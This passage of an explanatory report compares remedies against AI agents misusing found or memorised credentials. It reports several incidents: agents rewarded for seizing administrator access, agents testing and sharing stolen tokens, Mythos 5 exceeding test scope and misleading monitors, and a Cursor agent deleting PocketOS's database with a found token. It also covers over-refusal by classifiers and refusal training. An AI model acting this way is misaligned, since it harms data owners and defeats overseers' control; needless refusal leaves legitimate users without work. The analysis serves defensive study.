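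It is also unclear how much an intruder would gain. Public security advice and reports of past break-ins already describe common weaknesses, and an agent can inspect its target directly. To test the conjecture, a developer could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes scrubbed workplace chats, and compare how well they predict the security practices of organisations absent from both training sets. Comparing an old model with a new one would not be enough, because the new one might do better simply by being more capable.

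## Refusal training for credential use, compared with scrubbing

Scrubbing does nothing about credentials that an agent finds while working. Refusal training might keep the agent from using them, because it targets the use of the secret (condition 5).

Refusal training can teach a model not to state a secret it has memorised, or teach an agent not to use a credential that nobody gave it. Success with one does not guarantee the other. An agent that logs in with a memorised key writes it into a command and may never show it to anyone, so training a chatbot not to recite keys may not carry over. Conversely, an agent that finds a stranger's key could properly report it to the owner without trying it.

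### Withholding a memorised secret

Developers usually start by collecting requests for private data, pairing them with suitable refusals and fine-tuning the model on the pairs. Reinforcement learning then refines the behaviour. The model writes several answers to a request, a person or another model scores them, and training makes the better-scored answers more likely. To protect secrets, the scorer would mark down an answer that contains a plausible key and prefer one with an obvious placeholder.

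Refusal training changes what a model tends to output, but the key may still be in the weights. Zhao and colleagues got their six GitHub-matched keys by asking deployed systems to complete a piece of code, which looks nothing like asking for somebody's password. So a model may reliably refuse to give out passwords and still fill in a key when it completes a program.

A company that hosts a model can filter each answer before the user sees it. The filter has the same trouble recognising secrets as any scanner, but it can also compare the answer with the model's context. If the user pasted in a key, repeating it reveals nothing new. A key that appears nowhere in the context is either invented or memorised, and the filter can safely block both.

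### Leaving a found credential alone

To train an agent not to use stray credentials, a developer can build a simulated workspace, leave a token in a file, and set a task that would be easier with the token. The scorer then has to examine the agent's actions, because the finished work can be identical whether or not the agent used the token.

Training that scores only the finished work can teach the opposite of refusal. OpenAI found examples when it reviewed the training of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. In one task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time, and the training software rewarded it. Another agent had to recreate a hidden program, broke into the place where the original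 was stored, and was rewarded for handing in a copy. Neither agent used someone else's credential, but both were rewarded for using access that nobody had meant them to have. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the intrusion.

Agents seem most likely to do this when they are stuck. ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI says no model has solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agent that used a stranger's Hugging Face token on 13 May was also stuck, because it could not reach a file it needed. Practice tasks should therefore include some that have no permitted solution and reward the agent for stopping and reporting the obstacle. They should also include some in which using a credential is right, or the model may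 learn to refuse whenever it sees one.

Some evidence suggests that this sort of training helps. In a September 2026 assessment of the Claude incidents, Anthropic reports that adding more alignment training environments (practice tasks that reward good conduct) reduced what it calls biased reasoning, a selective reading of the evidence that favours whatever the model is already doing. In a simulated replica of the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models differ in many other ways, so the drop does not isolate the effect of the training. Anthropic also doubts how well the result carries over to real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

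### Classifiers as a second layer

A classifier here is a separate model that reads what the main model receives or does and can stop it. Some classifiers read the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when Claude Fable 5's classifiers flag a query, a less capable model answers instead. Others check actions. In the auto-review mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, another model examines each command that needs elevated permissions before it runs, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them.

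Checking actions works better for catching the use of found credentials, because the event to catch is a command that presents a token to a service, and the conversation before it may not look suspicious.

Both companies tested their customer safeguards on the incidents. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three of the main Claude incidents, and that the action classifiers in Claude Code would have blocked two. OpenAI says auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI also found that the rate at which a model attacks systems outside its task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with Codex's usual software and instructions instead of the plainer ones researchers use.

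These results are preliminary, and each company tested its own product on incidents it had already studied. Detection was also easy for the conversation classifiers, because the agents' assignment was openly a hacking exercise. The classifiers could have stopped the exercise at the outset, but they might equally have stopped an authorised exercise. The tests provide less evidence about agents that come across a token while doing routine work.

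Even a hundredfold reduction in the number of agents that attack may not be enough for a large group. Suppose that, without the safeguards, half of 1,200 agents would attack an outside system. With the safeguards, about six still would, and only one needs to succeed if the agents share what they steal.

An agent's reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic tried monitors that review finished runs for sabotage and recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too.

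### When using a found credential is right

An authorised penetration test would break the rule "Never use a credential that nobody gave you." In such a test, a company hires someone to attack its systems and find the weaknesses before criminals do. The tester is supposed to find passwords and try them. The client gives permission to attack certain systems, and this permission covers credentials that neither side knows about yet.

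An agent usually has only the user's word that this permission exists, and the user may not be entitled to give it. In *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*, Waqas (2026) reports that an engineer at the cloud company Railway admitted testing AI agents on a competitor, Primcloud. Primcloud's founder says the agents looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network, although no data was lost. The engineer could authorise what the agents did on his or her own computer, but only Primcloud could authorise a test of its systems.

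One solution is to check the customer in advance. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations that do defensive work can apply for access to Mythos. The application process establishes who the customer is, but the agent still has to stay within the systems that the customer is allowed to attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body entitled to run it. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, with the cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

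Refusal training could also stop an agent from helping a developer replace a leaked key, which programmers call rotating it. The agent has to read the old key, find every program that uses it, create a new key and cancel the old one. It handles a live secret throughout and may need an administrator's credential to issue the replacement. If it refuses because the request involves an exposed key, the key stays live for longer. The developer owns the account and has asked for the work, so there is no good reason to refuse.

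A stranger's key that an agent comes across is a harder case, because the agent would have to log in with the key to find out whether it works. Secret scanners do this routinely, but OpenAI's agents also checked that their 14 tokens worked before sharing them. A rule that lets an agent test any key it finds would therefore let it take the first step of an intrusion. A safer rule would let the agent report the key, untested, to its user or to the company that issued it.

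Credentials in an agent's own workspace are the most common hard case. Programmers leave them in a project's settings for programs to use, and a coding agent that runs the project's tests may use the database password there without anyone mentioning it. A rule that required explicit permission for each credential would make the agent almost useless. Permission has to depend on purpose, even for credentials that somebody handed over. OpenAI gave its agents a shared credential so that they could download software from its package server. The agents used it to build their message board, at first without exploiting any flaw.

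### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its main database on 24 April 2026 because an agent used a token for the wrong purpose. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

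The agent searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that Railway's tokens had no such limits and that this one could also delete live data. A single request erased the volume in nine seconds. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so the request erased them too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, car rental firms had no booking records for customers at the counter.

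Railway eventually recovered the data, which took two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

Some commenters blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," ACS reports. The two sides meant different things by "access". PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it, but had not told the agent to use it or to delete a volume.

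When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane presents this list as a written confession, but it is weaker evidence than that because an agent's account of why it acted may be only a plausible story. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 follow-up questions about its own incident, the answers were inconsistent. For example, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its reply.

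The agent's rules forbade guessing, as well as destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Crane quotes no rule about using tokens from unrelated files. The case shows that an agent may use a stray credential and that written instructions may not prevent destructive actions, but it does not test whether an agent would obey a plain instruction to leave found credentials alone. Such an instruction might help, given how much OpenAI's measured rate fell with better instructions and software.

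Crane concludes that a model's instructions are only advisory and that the services it connects to must enforce the limits. He wants tokens that work only for a stated operation and deletions that an agent cannot confirm by itself. Railway also turned to outside controls, as the title of its post suggests (Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, and Tom's Hardware reports that Railway extended this to requests from programs. If an agent made the same mistake again, the owner could undo it within that time.

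Neither scrubbing nor revocation would have helped PocketOS. The agent found the token in a file, so scrubbing the pretraining corpus would have made no difference. The token would not have been revoked, because it had not leaked to the public and PocketOS still wanted it to work.

### What developers measure

Developers' own tests concentrate on dramatic failures. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's newest models. The card includes tests of whether a model escapes from its test environment and whether it publishes harmful software packages. Both behaviors resemble the 2026 incidents, but neither test directly measures the failure at PocketOS, where an agent on an ordinary task used a token it happened to find.

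The results of such tests are also hard to interpret, because models often recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. With credentials, a model might leave a token alone because it suspects that someone is watching, or use it because it thinks the account is fake.

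Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran this test without its production safeguards, so the results describe the model's own training. The trade-off between helping defenders and refusing thieves is hard to avoid, because the same technical request can come from either. In general use, Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests.

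Classifiers can also catch harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards would sometimes do this but triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a false alarm was lower. But an average over all users can hide a serious problem for a few. If one session in 50 involved security work and the classifiers wrongly interrupted half of those, the average would rise by only one percentage point. Hugging Face ran into this problem when commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack.

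False alarms also affect people who do no security work. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's cyber safeguards in a footnote. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic has chosen a wider safety margin for now, while it works to reduce false alarms.

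A published safety assessment may reveal little about a particular failure. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had described a wide range of safety tests, including tests of how the model behaves as an agent, before the model deleted PocketOS's data. The tests may well have been sound, but no developer can test every combination of a stuck task, a forgotten token and a service that gives the token unlimited permissions.

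### Safety training on its own

The Claude incidents are a rare chance to see how safety training performs without classifiers. Anthropic explained in July that the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that customers get, because the aim was to measure what the models could do. Its first explanation for the attacks was that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise because they had been told they had no internet access.

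In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Its researchers had since rerun the models from various points in the incidents, changing the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system.

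The unreleased model stopped its attack when it discovered its target was a real company. In most of the reruns it kept going, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. This suggests that training should focus on permission. A rule against harming real systems fails if the model concludes that nothing around it is real, but a rule against using passwords without permission can still apply in a simulation.

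Severe failures of this kind seem to be rare in Anthropic's records. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which showed signs of internet access, found nothing else as serious as the four known incidents. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing the uncertainty the incidents had created.

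All of these models were at least working on an assigned task. Refusals can also fail when a user tries to defeat them, or disappear when someone retrains an open-weight model.

### The remedies compared

The table compares the remedies as they would work against an intruder's agent.

| | Scrubbing | Refusal training | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition it attacks | 1 and 2: the secret is in the data, and the model retains it | 5: the agent will use it | 4: it still works |
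| Protection against recall | Good for secrets that the filter catches | Partial | Complete once the issuer cancels the secret |
| Protection against search | None | Partial | Complete once the issuer cancels the secret |
| Protection against guessing | Very little, since ordinary text also teaches common passwords | Partial | Only if the owner replaces a weak password with a strong one |
| Cost to useful work | Low: some damaged training text | Moderate: blocks some legitimate security work | Can break programs that still use the key |
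| Effect on open weights | Lasts in new models, but cannot change weights already released | Users can train it away | Works against every model, old or new |
| Who must act | The model's developer | The model's developer, and whoever hosts it if there are classifiers | The issuer or the account's owner |

Revocation is the strongest remedy when it is possible, and it protects against thieves as well as agents. But someone has to notice the leak and be able to cancel the secret. For a password in a deleted text paste, with no issuer to notify and an owner who has forgotten the account, scrubbing may be the only practical way to keep a model from recalling it.

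Refusal training covers credentials that are supposed to keep working, such as the PocketOS token. A company cannot cancel every key an agent might find, because its own programs need them. Limits on what each token can do are a useful backup, since they still apply when the training fails.

The remedies can also support one another. A developer that scans its corpus for secrets before training could report them to the issuers as well as deleting them. Deletion would keep the keys out of the new model, and revocation by the issuers would make any copies in older models or on the web useless. Refusal training can help or hinder revocation, depending on whether the agent still helps developers replace leaked keys. If it refuses to touch a leaked key, the key stays live and an intruder could use it.
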